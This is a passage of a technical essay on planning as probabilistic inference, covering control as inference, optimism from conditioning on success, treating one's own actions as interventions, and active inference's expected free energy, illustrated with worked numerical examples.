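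In their experiment, a maximum-entropy learning method, Soft Actor-Critic, learned the wrong turn, while a standard method, PPO, learned the correct one. More training would not have helped, because the wrong turn scores higher under the maximum-entropy objective. Tripling the rewards would make the correct turn score higher. Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure with a simulated quadrotor drone. Soft Actor-Critic learned to fly it with simplified physics but not with realistic physics, while PPO succeeded with both. They still credit entropy with better exploration and robustness in many other tasks.

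### How the method developed

In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) addressed two problems with Attias's version: the planner had to fix the number of steps in advance, and the plan it found didn't in general maximise expected reward. They removed the need for a fixed number of steps by making the length of the task random. If the agent discounts each further step by a factor of 0.9, the prior probability that the task ends at step T is 0.1 × 0.9^T. They then rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and treated the reward at the final step as the probability of success. This makes the overall probability of success exactly proportional to the agent's expected discounted reward.

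Their method also conditions repeatedly: it infers the actions given success, makes the result the new policy, and infers again. At the fork, the rescaled rewards are 1, 0, 0.75 and 0.75. The probability of going right is 60% after one round and 53% after two. Left is ahead after three, because the policy has by then stopped choosing the bad restaurant, and left reaches 90% after ten. Repeated conditioning thus moves the woman from a spread-out choice to commitment. In their experiments, Toussaint and Storkey sped this up by giving all the probability to the best action in each round.

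The exponential came from control theory. In work from 2006 that Levine reviews, Todorov treated choosing an action as choosing the next state. He penalized control by how far it moves the world from how the world would evolve without control, according to the survey *Planning as Inference in Probabilistic Models*. The usual planning equations contain a maximum, which makes them hard to solve. With Todorov's penalty, taking exponentials makes them linear, like the backward messages above, which are simple averages.

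In *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, Kappen (2008) worked out a version for continuous movement with noise, in which a path's weight falls exponentially with its cost. He noticed that noise affects when to choose as well as what to choose. In his example, a drunken spider on its way home can cross a narrow bridge or walk around a lake. The spider does better to put off the choice until it is closer to the lake, because steering to either side earlier takes effort and its swaying may take it there anyway. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) then restated Todorov's problems as minimising a KL divergence, which let them use approximate inference on a block-stacking task and a cooperative game that were too complex to solve exactly.

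Ziebart used the same model to infer someone's rewards from their actions. Rawlik and colleagues derived new learning algorithms from the theory in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010). Levine's tutorial put this work into one notation and linked it to learning with neural networks.

### What the posterior is not

Nobody ever observes an optimality variable, so we shouldn't read 52% as the woman's credence that she will turn right. Levine points out that deleting these variables and keeping only the weights exp(r) gives the same results, and Ziebart's version of the model doesn't use them. Tolpin also avoids them, and calls devices of this kind "fictitious observations".

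If the woman always goes to the best restaurant she knows of, an observer should be nearly certain that she will turn left. The 52% figure describes a different woman, who wanders at random and happens to pass a test. The first woman can apply this test to imagined walks using rejection sampling, as in the example of choosing a flat. She imagines random walks to the restaurants until she accepts one, and over many searches 52% of the walks she accepts turn right. If she then takes the walk she accepted, her policy is to turn right with probability 52%, which is also the correct forecast of what she will do. If she uses the posterior differently, for example by following its most probable path, 52% describes neither her policy nor the correct forecast.

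The starting distribution isn't a forecast either. Levine notes that a change in the rewards can always replace uneven starting probabilities. Starting with an 80% probability of turning right has the same effect as starting with 50% and adding ln 4, or about 1.39, to the reward for turning right. She couldn't replace a real belief about what she will do with a preference in this way. So Spohn and Levi's objection to credences about one's own options doesn't apply to control as inference, although it may apply to active inference, which treats goals as the agent's prior beliefs.

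Tolpin also puts the distribution over complete rules for acting. Each rule gets a weight equal to the exponential of its expected reward, and the agent is uncertain about which rule to follow. This makes a difference when the agent faces the same choice twice. Suppose the woman can take a prize worth 1 tonight or wait. If she waits, she can take it tomorrow, and after that the offer ends.

Suppose a person can take a prize once, either tonight or tomorrow. Under a maximum-entropy policy, she draws a new action each evening. Taking the prize tonight, taking it tomorrow and never taking it have weights e, e and 1, so she takes it tonight 42% of the time and gets it on one evening or the other 84% of the time. Under Tolpin's scheme, she draws one rule for both evenings, either "take it" or "wait", with weights e and 1. She takes the prize tonight 73% of the time and otherwise never gets it.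 In Tolpin's own example, the choice comes back after waiting only half the time, and the chance of taking the prize at each opportunity is 55% with fresh draws and 73% with a single rule.

### What each action leaves open

At the fork, conditioning reduced the woman's uncertainty about her path only from 2 bits to 1.77. Her actions remove the rest by the time she sits down to eat. The chain rule divides the 1.77 bits into 1.00 for the first turn and an average of 0.77 for the restaurant. Her remaining uncertainty after the turn is 1 bit if she goes right, because the two restaurants there are equally good, and 0.53 bits if she goes left, because she will probably choose the good one.

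Suppose she plans again after turning left. Levine shows that she can ignore how she got there, because only her present state and the steps still to come affect the calculation. Conditioning again gives the good restaurant a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. Her first plan already implied this, since 42.6% is 88% of the 48.4% it gave to turning left. When outcomes are certain and the calculation is exact, planning again removes the paths she can no longer take and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

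She could therefore draw a whole path before setting out, or draw each turn as she comes to it, and any given path would have the same probability under both methods. But drawing the whole path first commits her to a restaurant at the fork before she sets out. If she draws turn by turn, she enters the street with only a partial plan and has no decision to undo if she finds one of the restaurants shut.

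## When does conditioning mislead the planner?

Conditioning can mislead a planner that confuses what it controls with what it can only observe. At the fork in the road, every turn led where the woman expected, but when outcomes depend on chance, supposing that things went well changes her beliefs about her luck as well as about what she did. She may then choose a risky act because she has counted on being lucky. An agent can also go wrong by treating an action it has just produced as evidence about the world.

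### Counting on luck

Suppose the woman can choose a safe act that pays 1 or a lottery that pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise pays nothing. The lottery pays 0.6 on average, so she should choose the safe act if she wants the highest average reward. Control as inference favors the lottery if the two acts start out equally likely. In this calculation, we subtract 3 from every reward so that exp(reward) is never more than 1.

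1. If she chooses the safe act, the optimality variable equals 1 with probability exp(1 − 3) = 0.135.
2. If she chooses the lottery, it equals 1 for certain when she wins and with probability exp(0 − 3) = 0.05 when she loses. The overall probability is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she chose the lottery, given success, is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.135), or 64%.

If she follows this policy, she gets 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.74 on average. She would average 0.80 by tossing a coin between the two acts, so planning this way is worse than not planning.

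Conditioning on success also changes the odds of the lottery. Given that she chose it and succeeded, the probability that she won is 0.2/0.24, or 83%, although the real probability is 20%. Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it can influence the world as well as its own actions, with a penalty that depends on how far it moves the world from its true behaviour. With an 83% chance of winning, the lottery would pay 2.50 on average. The penalty is the KL divergence from the true odds, which is 0.93. Subtracting it leaves 1.57, more than the 1 from the safe act.

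An agent that reasons like this can ignore the risk of disaster. Suppose a second gamble pays 2 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01, for an average of about −8. The disaster contributes almost nothing to the probability of success, so conditioning gives this gamble a 73% probability against the same safe act, and would do so even if the loss were a million.

Larger rewards don't help either. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 made the woman almost certain to take the best path at the fork, but it makes her almost certain to choose the original lottery over the safe act, because a win then has an enormous weight.

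These mistakes come from the exponential, not from conditioning alone. In Toussaint and Storkey's method, the probability of success is proportional to the reward. Dividing the rewards by 3 gives the safe act a success probability of 1/3 and the lottery 0.2. Conditioning once then gives the lottery a probability of 37.5%, and repeated conditioning moves it towards zero. The exponential has the advantage of handling a total reward spread over many steps, but it makes one big win count for more than its share of the average.

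### Holding the odds of the world fixed

Levine's remedy is to let the planner change only its policy. When it looks for a distribution over trajectories that fits success, it must leave the probabilities of the world's responses as they are. The change affects one line of the backward calculation. Plain conditioning gives an action the value

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[exp(V(next state))]

where E is the average over the states that may follow. With the odds held fixed, this becomes

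Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(next state)]

The original rule gives the lottery a value of ln(0.2e³ + 0.8e⁰) = 1.57, while the corrected rule gives it the ordinary average, 0.6. The safe act is worth 1 under both rules. If the planner chooses each act with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, the corrected rule gives the lottery a probability of e^0.6/(e^0.6 + e¹) = 1.82/(1.82 + 2.72), or 40%.

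This is no longer ordinary conditioning on success, which Levine concedes is a little unsatisfying. He shows that it is still approximate inference, in which the planner looks for the distribution closest to the true posterior among those that leave the world's transition probabilities unchanged.

The corrected planner still chooses the lottery 40% of the time because, as at the fork, it maximises reward plus entropy. If it maximised expected reward alone, it would never choose the lottery, because choosing it with probability p gives an average reward of 1 − 0.4p. Multiplying the rewards by 10 reduces the corrected planner's probability of choosing the lottery from 40% to 1.8%.

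### How types of inference weigh entropy

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues ask what kind of inference would give the 0% answer exactly. They describe each type of inference as a search for the highest-scoring trial distribution q over states and actions. In every type, q scores higher when it puts its probability on likely, well-rewarded trajectories. The types differ in how much q's uncertainty adds to its score.

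Let f be the weight of a trajectory, meaning its probability under the world's dynamics, given its actions, times the exponential of its reward. Standard inference minimises the variational free energy:

F(q) = −Σ q ln f − H(q)

This equals the KL divergence of q from the posterior, up to a constant, so it is lowest when q is the posterior. The chain rule splits the entropy H(q) into two parts at each step, leaving aside the uncertainty about the starting state:

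H(action | state) + H(next state | state, action)

The first part covers what the agent does, and the second covers how the world responds. The types of inference that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compare differ in which of these parts they keep.

| Type of inference | Entropy it credits at each step | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Action given state, plus next state given both | The full posterior |
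| Planning | Next state given state and action | The best policy |
| Marginal MAP | Next state given state and action, minus the information that the state and action share | The best fixed sequence of actions |
| MAP | None | The most probable single trajectory |

MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", or most probable given the evidence. Marginal MAP adds up the possible outcomes of each sequence of actions but requires the agent to fix the whole sequence in advance. When every outcome is certain, MAP, marginal MAP and planning find the same best plan. At the fork, that plan is for the woman to go left to the good restaurant.

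The weights for planning follow from treating the policy as something to choose instead of something to infer.

1. Write the quantity to maximise as the logarithm of the total weight of all trajectories under a policy π, where each trajectory's weight is f times the probabilities that π gives to its actions.
2. The logarithm of a total equals the highest value, over all trial distributions q, of the average log weight plus the entropy of q.
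3. The policy enters this expression only through the average of ln π(action | state). For a given q, that average is highest when π gives each action the same probability as q does, and it then equals −H(action | state).
4. The entropy of q contains +H(action | state). The two terms cancel and leave only H(next state | state, action).

Compared with marginal inference, planning therefore subtracts the uncertainty about the action given the state. In the free energy, which the agent minimises, this becomes a positive term, the planning correction:

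Σ H(action | state), summed over the steps

*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) derives an equivalent form, the joint uncertainty about state and action minus the uncertainty about state alone.

We can check the correction on the lottery with the odds fixed. Choosing the lottery 40% of the time gives an average reward of 0.84 and an entropy of 0.67 nats, for a total of 1.51. Always choosing the safe act gives a reward of 1 and an entropy of 0, for a total of 1, so marginal inference ranks the mixture higher. The correction removes the entropy term, which leaves scores of 0.84 for the mixture and 1 for the safe act, so the safe act now ranks higher.

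### The planning correction does not remove optimism

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' method also has a risk parameter, λ. They multiply the rewards by λ before taking the exponential, and divide the final logarithm by λ. A policy's score is

(1/λ) ln E[exp(λ × total reward)]

The safe act scores 1 for every λ. The lottery scores (1/λ) ln(0.2e^(3λ) + 0.8), which is 1.57 when λ = 1 and 0.68 when λ = 0.1. Its score approaches 0.6 as λ approaches zero. The lottery scores higher than the safe act when λ is above about 0.45, so with λ = 1, a planner using the planning correction chooses the lottery every time.

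This happens because the score equals the average reward under q, minus 1/λ times the KL divergence of q's odds for the world from the true odds. With λ = 1, the planner can assume better odds than the true ones for a moderate penalty. As λ approaches zero, the penalty for any departure from the true odds grows without limit. In that limit the planner has to use the true odds, as Levine's restriction requires.

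The lottery's probability depends on two separate choices, whether the odds are fixed and whether uncertainty about the action earns credit.

| | With credit for action entropy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Odds can shift (λ = 1) | 64% | 100% |
| Odds fixed (λ → 0) | 40% | 0% |

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the planning correction as an answer to optimism because it penalises plans that rely on lucky outcomes. The lottery shows that it does so only when the odds are also fixed. Otherwise, it raises the lottery's probability from 64% to 100%.

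An agent with λ = 1 isn't necessarily making a mistake. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues offer λ as a way to set an agent's appetite for risk, and someone who needs 3 to pay off a debt tonight may have good reason to gamble. Using λ = 1 is a mistake when the designer meant the rewards to be averaged and chose the exponential only because it made inference convenient.

### Does planning remove uncertainty about the output?

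The planning correction supports a limited version of the claim that planning reduces uncertainty about one's own output. It cancels the credit that marginal inference gives to action entropy, but it doesn't reward certainty. Once the woman has turned right at the fork, she can choose between two equally good restaurants, and the corrected score is the same whether she always goes to one of them or tosses a coin. Planning therefore needs to narrow the distribution only where one action is better than another.

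The correction applies only to uncertainty that remains once the agent knows the state. It doesn't penalise a diner who eats in the garden when it is sunny and indoors when it rains, because her choice is certain once she knows the weather.

Marginal MAP rules out this plan because it looks for the single choice that does best across all weathers. In the earlier example, choosing before seeing the sky is worth 7, while waiting to see it is worth 8.5. Suppose a third restaurant is worth 8 in any weather but needs a booking today. A planner using marginal MAP would book it because 8 is more than 7, but a planner that accounts for its own later choice would wait, since waiting is worth 8.5.

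These results describe the plan at the end of an unlimited search, so they are consistent with stopping earlier when thinking is costly.

### What happened when planners used each type

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested these differences on problems whose states have many parts, which can give too many combinations for an exact planner to list. Their method, value belief propagation, keeps beliefs about small groups of parts and passes messages between the groups until the beliefs agree. If the state has only one part, the method is equivalent to ordinary exact planning. Otherwise it is approximate and may not converge.

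The first experiment used 5,000 small random problems with two actions and four time steps. Each problem gave a reward of 1 if a certain part of the state had the right value at the end. The problems varied in how random the world was, and all were small enough to compute the exact answers for comparison. When the world was highly random, value belief propagation chose better actions than any other type of inference, including exact marginal MAP. When the world was nearly predictable, exact MAP and exact marginal MAP did better.

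The result for random worlds is good evidence that the type of inference matters, because an approximate version of the right calculation beat an exact version of the wrong one. In predictable worlds, the types of inference imply the same actions, so the approximation was the main source of error.

Another experiment shows how strangely a planner can behave when it can't foresee its own reactions. An agent has to be at the goal, one of six locations, when the game ends, and it also controls a dial. At the highest setting, it can move wherever it likes, but the move that reaches the goal depends on where it is. Each lower setting gives it less control but a greater chance of landing on the goal whatever move it makes. The agent earns 1 if it finishes at the goal with the dial at the highest setting, and 0.33 if it finishes there with the dial any lower. Each time it turns the dial, it lands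 at a random location away from the goal.

Value belief propagation left the dial alone, waited until the last step, and moved to the goal from wherever it was, earning 1. An idealised marginal MAP planner spent its first five moves turning the dial to the bottom and earned 0.33. It could see its location and replanned at every step, but it evaluated each plan as if all later moves had to be fixed in advance. Perfect MAP inference earned about 0.13 on average.

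The last test used 60 problems from the 2011 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, ten in each of six domains. Each problem ran for 40 steps, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues averaged the rewards over 30 runs. Four domains scored below 0.05 on a scale of randomness from 0 to 1. The other two were a domain based on the Game of Life, at 0.18, and one about keeping a computer network running, at 0.23.

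In these two domains, value belief propagation did clearly better than SOGBOFA-LC, an approximate marginal MAP planner from the family of methods that finished second in the 2018 competition. In the other four, it was competitive with the best existing methods. These results fit the theory, but they are a weaker test than the random problems because every planner was approximate and no domain was random enough to show sharp differences between the types of inference.

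More recently, Nuijten and colleagues tested agents in three simulated grid worlds where they also had to gather information. Removing the planning correction made the agents perform worse, and so did removing the separate corrections that active inference uses to encourage information-seeking.

### Taking one's own output as evidence

An agent can also misuse conditioning after it has acted. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from a long record of what the expert opened and found, but the record leaves out what the expert knew.

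The model is a perfect forecaster of the expert. It gives 50% to each box, and once it sees the expert open the left one, it correctly predicts a prize. Now suppose the model has to act for itself, by drawing an action from its forecast. It draws "left" at random. If it then conditions on this action as it would on the expert's, it computes

P(prize left | open left) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

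The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open the left box if the prize were on the left or on the right. But the expert didn't choose this time. The model's random draw was equally likely to come out "left" in either case, so both numbers should be 0.5:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The model should still assign equal probability to each box. Instead, its uncertainty about the prize has fallen from 1 bit to zero without any new evidence. If it had drawn "right", it would have assigned probability 1 to the prize being on the right. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

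Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Statisticians write do(open left) for an action imposed from outside, independently of its usual causes. Such an action can change what happens afterwards, but it gives no evidence about those causes. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, since that is an observation.

Ortega and colleagues apply the same diagnosis to the method of planning by supposing success. The agent chooses its goal, so it shouldn't treat the goal as a fact it has observed. In the lottery example, conditioning on success raised the probability of a win from 20% to 83%, but wanting to win 3 isn't evidence that the ticket will win.

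### How the delusion feeds on itself

With two boxes, the model finds out the truth as soon as it looks inside. The delusion does more harm when each result is only weak evidence. Ortega and colleagues built a model of an expert who plays a machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model doesn't know which arm is best and has to play 20 rounds.

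Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. A loss has a probability of 0.25 if arm 3 is the best and 0.75 if it isn't, so the loss alone should divide the odds that arm 3 is the best, compared with any other arm, by 3. But if the model also counts its own choice as evidence, it multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in arm 3 every time it pulls that arm and loses.

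Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. When the model conditioned on its own actions, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of them, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, won only five times, and never tried arm 1. When it treated its actions as interventions, it explored more at first, and over the last five rounds of all three runs, it chose arm 1 in 14 of 15 pulls. Three runs are too few to measure the difference between the methods, but the arithmetic explains why a model that conditions on its own actions gets stuck.

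The corrected method is equivalent to Thompson sampling. In each round, the agent samples a hypothesis about the world in proportion to its current credence, then acts as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. On the policy reading, its action distribution therefore reflects its credence about the world. The distribution narrows as the agent learns from results, but acting alone does not narrow it.

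### When is an action an intervention?

A record of actions and results can't by itself show which calculation is right. Suppose a host waits until someone opens a box and then puts the prize inside it. The record would look exactly like the expert's, with a prize in every opened box, but here opening the left box would guarantee that it contains the prize. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the agent needs to know what causes what, as well as how often things go together.

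The remedy also assumes that the agent's choice shares no hidden cause with the fact it is uncertain about. A random draw by the model satisfies this assumption, but Newcomb's problem violates it because the same features of the agent affect both her choice and the earlier forecast. In the earlier example, the woman thought it 42% likely that the predictor had forecast one box. This rises to 90% if she conditions on taking one box, but stays at 42% if she treats her act as an intervention. Philosophers disagree about which of these numbers should guide her, and the example of the boxes doesn't settle that dispute.

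The mistake makes no difference when the agent can see everything the expert saw. If a label shows where the prize is, the model's choice adds nothing to what it already knows, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The error is small when the agent's observations reveal most of what was hidden. Ortega and colleagues compare the required separation with a mechanism that neuroscientists have proposed. In this proposal, the brain sends a copy of each muscle command to the sensory system, which can then discount the expected sensations. This may be why people can't tickle themselves.

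For a language model, the words it generates are actions and the words a user types are observations, but both become part of the same text. Suppose a user asks who wrote a research paper, and the model guesses "Maxwell". People who named a paper's author in the training data often knew who it was, so the name is good evidence when a person writes it. If the model treats its own guess the same way, it will continue as though Maxwell were the author. This example comes from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024). If the paper's title page is in the text, the model has little reason to guess and the problem mostly disappears.

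### Learning from an expert or from one's own attempts

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a model to treat its own actions as interventions. The model predicts what an expert who knows the hidden facts would do, then draws its own action, which goes into the record of the episode. The expert says what he would have done at that point. The training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, not for the action it drew. Because the record includes the model's own actions whether or not they were right, the model learns not to treat them as signs of hidden knowledge.

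This requires an expert who is available throughout training, because old records are not enough. Suppose the model opens the right box in an episode where the expert opened the left. The record doesn't show what would have happened next. A record in which the expert opened the right box first can't replace it, because the prize was in a different place in that episode. More records of the same kind don't solve the problem.

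Douglas and colleagues found that a model doesn't need the expert if it trains on its own attempts and sees whether they succeeded. In their test, a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, had to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five changed at random. The model first learned from experts who knew the whole code and always opened the lock. It then trained on its own games, which were labeled as failures when it got the code wrong.

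Before this further training, the model predicted that the lock would open once it had set the switches, as the lock always had for the experts. Douglas and colleagues found that the training reduced the KL divergence between the model's forecasts of success and the true chances from 1.39 to 0.18. The rate at which the model found the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A successful correction should have this result here, because the model had no information about the hidden part of the code. Training could make its forecasts more accurate but couldn't help it find the code.

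The padlock model improved only because the record of each attempt included whether the lock had opened. Ortega and colleagues warn that further training will instead confirm a language model's delusions if its output goes back into its training data as ordinary text.

### Doubting one's own later moves

Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure, predictor-policy incoherence, in which an agent's first move changes the forecast of its later moves. In their example, a player chooses a heart or a diamond in each of three rounds. The best plan is to choose three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does next, and any other sequence loses.

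A model learns from players who choose at random. Of those who start with a diamond, only a quarter go on to win, because they have to choose two more diamonds by luck. Of those who start with a heart, half win. Conditioning on a win therefore gives a first diamond a probability of

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3

But if the model did start with a diamond and kept conditioning on a win, it would choose a diamond in both remaining rounds and be certain to win. It avoids the best opening because it predicts that it will later play as random players do. The blogger who wrongly expected to leave out idea X made a similar mistake.

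Suppose the model now plays many games with its new policy and learns only from the ones it wins. The players in its data now always finish the sequence once they have started with a diamond. The probability of a first diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after this round, to 2/3 after the next, and to 4/5 after that. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process approaches an optimal policy for games that end in a simple win or loss, as long as every action had a nonzero probability at the start. The same repeated conditioning took the woman at the fork from a mixture of paths to the best one.

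The process was tested on noughts and crosses. A small model learned from all 255,168 possible games and then played against an opponent who moved at random, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth 0.5. Playing first, the model scored 0.57 on average. Conditioning on victory raised this to 0.71, and two rounds of further training on its own games raised it to 0.83. The further training also raised the conditioned model's score when playing second, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it used only games in which the model had played first.

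The model clearly played better, but the evidence about why is weaker. Douglas and colleagues also measured how much conditioning on victory changed the model's policy. This measure should eventually fall to zero if the incoherence disappears, but when the model played first, it went from 4.48 to 4.05 and then up to 4.63. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which predicts a fall only in the long run, but the experiment can't show that the model played better because it had become more coherent.

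Douglas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may reduce both problems in AI assistants, since it also trains a model on its own outputs. They are extrapolating from small models and artificial games. They also point out that developers might sometimes want to keep these errors, because a model that misjudges what it can control, or doubts that it will carry out a long sequence of moves, will be worse at some tasks developers don't want it to be able to do.

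## What does active inference do differently?

Active inference is a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain the brain. In this theory, the agent predicts that it will get what it prefers, then acts to make the prediction come true. This prediction replaces the artificial "success" event that control as inference adds to the agent's model and conditions on. The theory explains separately how such predictions move a limb and how they select a plan.

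### Moving an arm by predicting that it has moved

Suppose a woman's elbow is at 90 degrees and she is about to straighten it to 120. On the usual account, her brain sends her muscles a command. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, propose that it sends a prediction of what she would feel with her elbow at 120 degrees. Signals from her muscles indicate 90 degrees, which leaves an error of 30 degrees. *The Anatomy of Inference* describes two ways to remove such an error. She can revise her expectation to 90 degrees, or the error can drive a movement that makes the expectation correct.

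According to *Reflections on agranular architecture*, predictions about the outside world change to fit the senses, while reflex arcs can directly fulfil predictions about the body. A reflex arc is a short nerve pathway from the muscle to the spinal cord and back, like the one that produces the knee jerk. The paper describes the brain's signal as an "intention" rather than a "command" because the signal doesn't specify how hard each muscle should pull. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) treats the prediction as the set point of a feedback loop, like the temperature set on a thermostat.

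Adams and colleagues rely on anatomical evidence. The nerve fibres that run from the motor cortex to the spinal cord resemble the fibres that, on this theory, carry predictions backwards through the visual cortex. The resemblance would be odd if the motor fibres carried commands. This is suggestive, but similar wiring doesn't establish that the motor fibres carry predictions too.

The prediction is false when the brain makes it, because the arm hasn't moved yet. An ordinary credence should change to fit the evidence from the muscles, but if this one did, the woman would stay still. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* points out that action reduces the error only by changing what she senses, so the reflex can't revise the prediction. The brain therefore has to hold on to the prediction until the arm has moved. This makes it an unusual sort of belief, similar to the picture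 that gets Yudkowsky out of bed, which he counts as a plan because its function is to control his body.

### Scoring a plan

Reflexes don't determine which movement the brain should predict. For this, active inference gives the agent a distribution over policies, where "policy" means a fixed sequence of actions. The probability of a policy π is

P(π) = p₀(π) exp(−γG(π)) / Z

Here p₀ is the starting distribution, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and G(π) is the policy's expected free energy, where lower is better. The precision γ sets how strongly differences in G affect the probabilities. This is the earlier formula for effortful thinking, with −G as the utility and γ in place of b, so only G is new.

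Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, define it for a single step as

G(π) = E[ln q(s | π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

The first term uses q, the agent's actual prediction of the hidden state s under π. The second uses a biased model, p̃, which gives high probability to the observations o that the agent prefers. E is the average over the states and observations that the agent predicts under π.

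Splitting G into two parts makes it easier to interpret.

1. Write the biased model as p̃(o) q(s | o), which is the agent's preference for an observation times what it would believe about the state after making it.
2. Put this into the definition and separate the terms:
 G = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[ln q(s | o) − ln q(s | π)]
3. The first average measures how much the agent likes the observations it expects. The second is the expected KL divergence of its beliefs after the observation from its beliefs before, or its expected information gain.

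A policy therefore scores well if it leads to preferred outcomes, provides information, or does both. The other common way of splitting the score follows from the first.

4. The information gain equals H(o) − H(o | s), the agent's uncertainty about what it will observe, minus the uncertainty it would still have if it knew the state.
5. Put this in place of the second average, and combine H(o) with the preferences:
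 G = D(q(o | π) ‖ p̃(o)) + H(o | s)

The first term, called risk, is the KL divergence of the observations the agent expects from the ones it prefers. The second, called ambiguity, is high when the same state can produce many different observations.

Some versions of the theory state the preferences over hidden states instead. The biased model is then p̃(s) p(o | s), and the risk compares expected states with preferred ones. Millidge and colleagues describe the two versions as mathematically equivalent, but this holds only if the preferences match. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) finds a single definition that yields all the usual splits, but that definition permits only some preferences over observations. For example, suppose a food sensor is right 90% of the time. An agent that wants the reading "food" with probability 99% can't express this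 as a preference about food, because even if food were certain, the sensor would read "food" only 90% of the time.

### A maze with a card

The standard illustration is a rat in a maze, standing where two arms meet. Food is equally likely to be in the left arm or the right, and the rat can't leave an arm once it has entered. A card nearby points to the food.

Before reading the card, the rat has 1 bit of uncertainty about where the food is. Reading the card removes that uncertainty, so it provides 1 bit of information, or ln 2 = 0.69 nats, the unit of G. Suppose the rat's preferences give probability 0.57 to finding food, 0.01 to finding an empty arm, and 0.14 each to seeing a blank wall, a card that points left and a card that points right. The table shows the scores for the rat's first move, with equal starting probabilities.

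| First move | −E[ln p̃(o)] | Information gain | G | Probability, γ = 1 | Probability, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and look at the wall | 1.97 | 0 | 1.97 | 19% | 5% |
| Read the card | 1.97 | 0.69 | 1.27 | 39% | 81% |
| Enter the left arm | 2.58 | 0.69 | 1.89 | 21% | 7% |
| Enter the right arm | 2.58 | 0.69 | 1.89 | 21% | 7% |

The rat likes the card no more than the wall, but when γ = 1, the one bit of information from the card makes the rat twice as likely to read it as to stay put. Entering an arm is just as informative, because an empty arm would show that the food is in the other one. But the 50% chance of getting stuck in an empty arm counts against entering.

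Splitting G into risk and ambiguity instead gives the same score. The rat expects each pointing direction with probability 0.5 and prefers each with probability 0.14, so the risk is ln(0.5/0.14) = 1.27. A reliable card has no ambiguity, so G is also 1.27. If the card were right only 90% of the time, the ambiguity would be 0.33, G would rise to 1.60, and the information gain would fall from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

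Suppose the card points left. Reading it again would provide no new information, and entering the left arm now leads to food for certain. The probability of entering the left arm rises to 66% when γ = 1 and 99% when γ = 4. So the agent's curiosity disappears once it has the information, without any instruction to stop exploring.

The precision, γ, determines how far this planning narrows the distribution. The distribution over the first move has an entropy of 2 bits when γ = 0, 1.93 bits when γ = 1 and 0.99 bits when γ = 4. A very high γ puts almost all the probability on the card.

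Whether these probabilities are the rat's credences about its own action depends on how it chooses that action. If it samples from the distribution, its 39% chance of reading the card is also an accurate forecast. But active inference agents often take the most probable action every time. A rat that did so would always read the card, so a credence of 39% would be badly calibrated, and the search reading would fit better.

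### Is curiosity about the card special to active inference?

A planner that maximises expected reward would also read the card, provided it accounts for its later observations. Suppose food is worth 1 and the rat has two moves. Entering an arm at once is worth 0.5 on average. Reading the card and then following it is worth 1, so reading the card adds 0.5. The diner had the same reason to wait to see the weather before choosing a restaurant.

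A planner that fixes both moves in advance would miss the value of reading the card. "Read the card, then enter the left arm" finds food half the time, no more often than entering the left arm at once. Active inference in its original form also scored fixed sequences, so its term for preferred outcomes misses this value too. The information gain term compensates by adding to the score of sequences that include reading the card, without working out what the rat will do with the information.

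The two approaches differ when information does not help the rat get more reward. Suppose both arms contain food, and the card shows whether a light is on in another building. An expected-reward planner gives this card no value. Active inference still gives it a value of one bit, so when γ = 1, the rat reads the card with probability 18% and looks at the wall with probability 9%.

This can be an advantage if the rat might later need the information in a way its model doesn't include. However, the rate at which it trades food for information is hard to justify. A random seven-digit phone number carries 23 bits, so an agent that included the number in its hidden states would multiply the odds of looking it up by ten million. A designer can prevent this by leaving phone numbers out of the model or by making the preference for food more extreme. Either way, the designer rather than the theory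 determines how much curiosity is worth.

### Two ways to put a goal into a model

In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) identify three differences between the two frameworks. In control as inference, the agent looks for a rule that gives an action in each state, while in active inference it looks for a fixed sequence of actions. Control as inference also originally assumed that the agent can see the state, while active inference assumes that the agent has to infer it from observations. Millidge and colleagues show how to remove these two differences by reformulating one framework or the other, but they consider the third, which concerns goals, irreducible.

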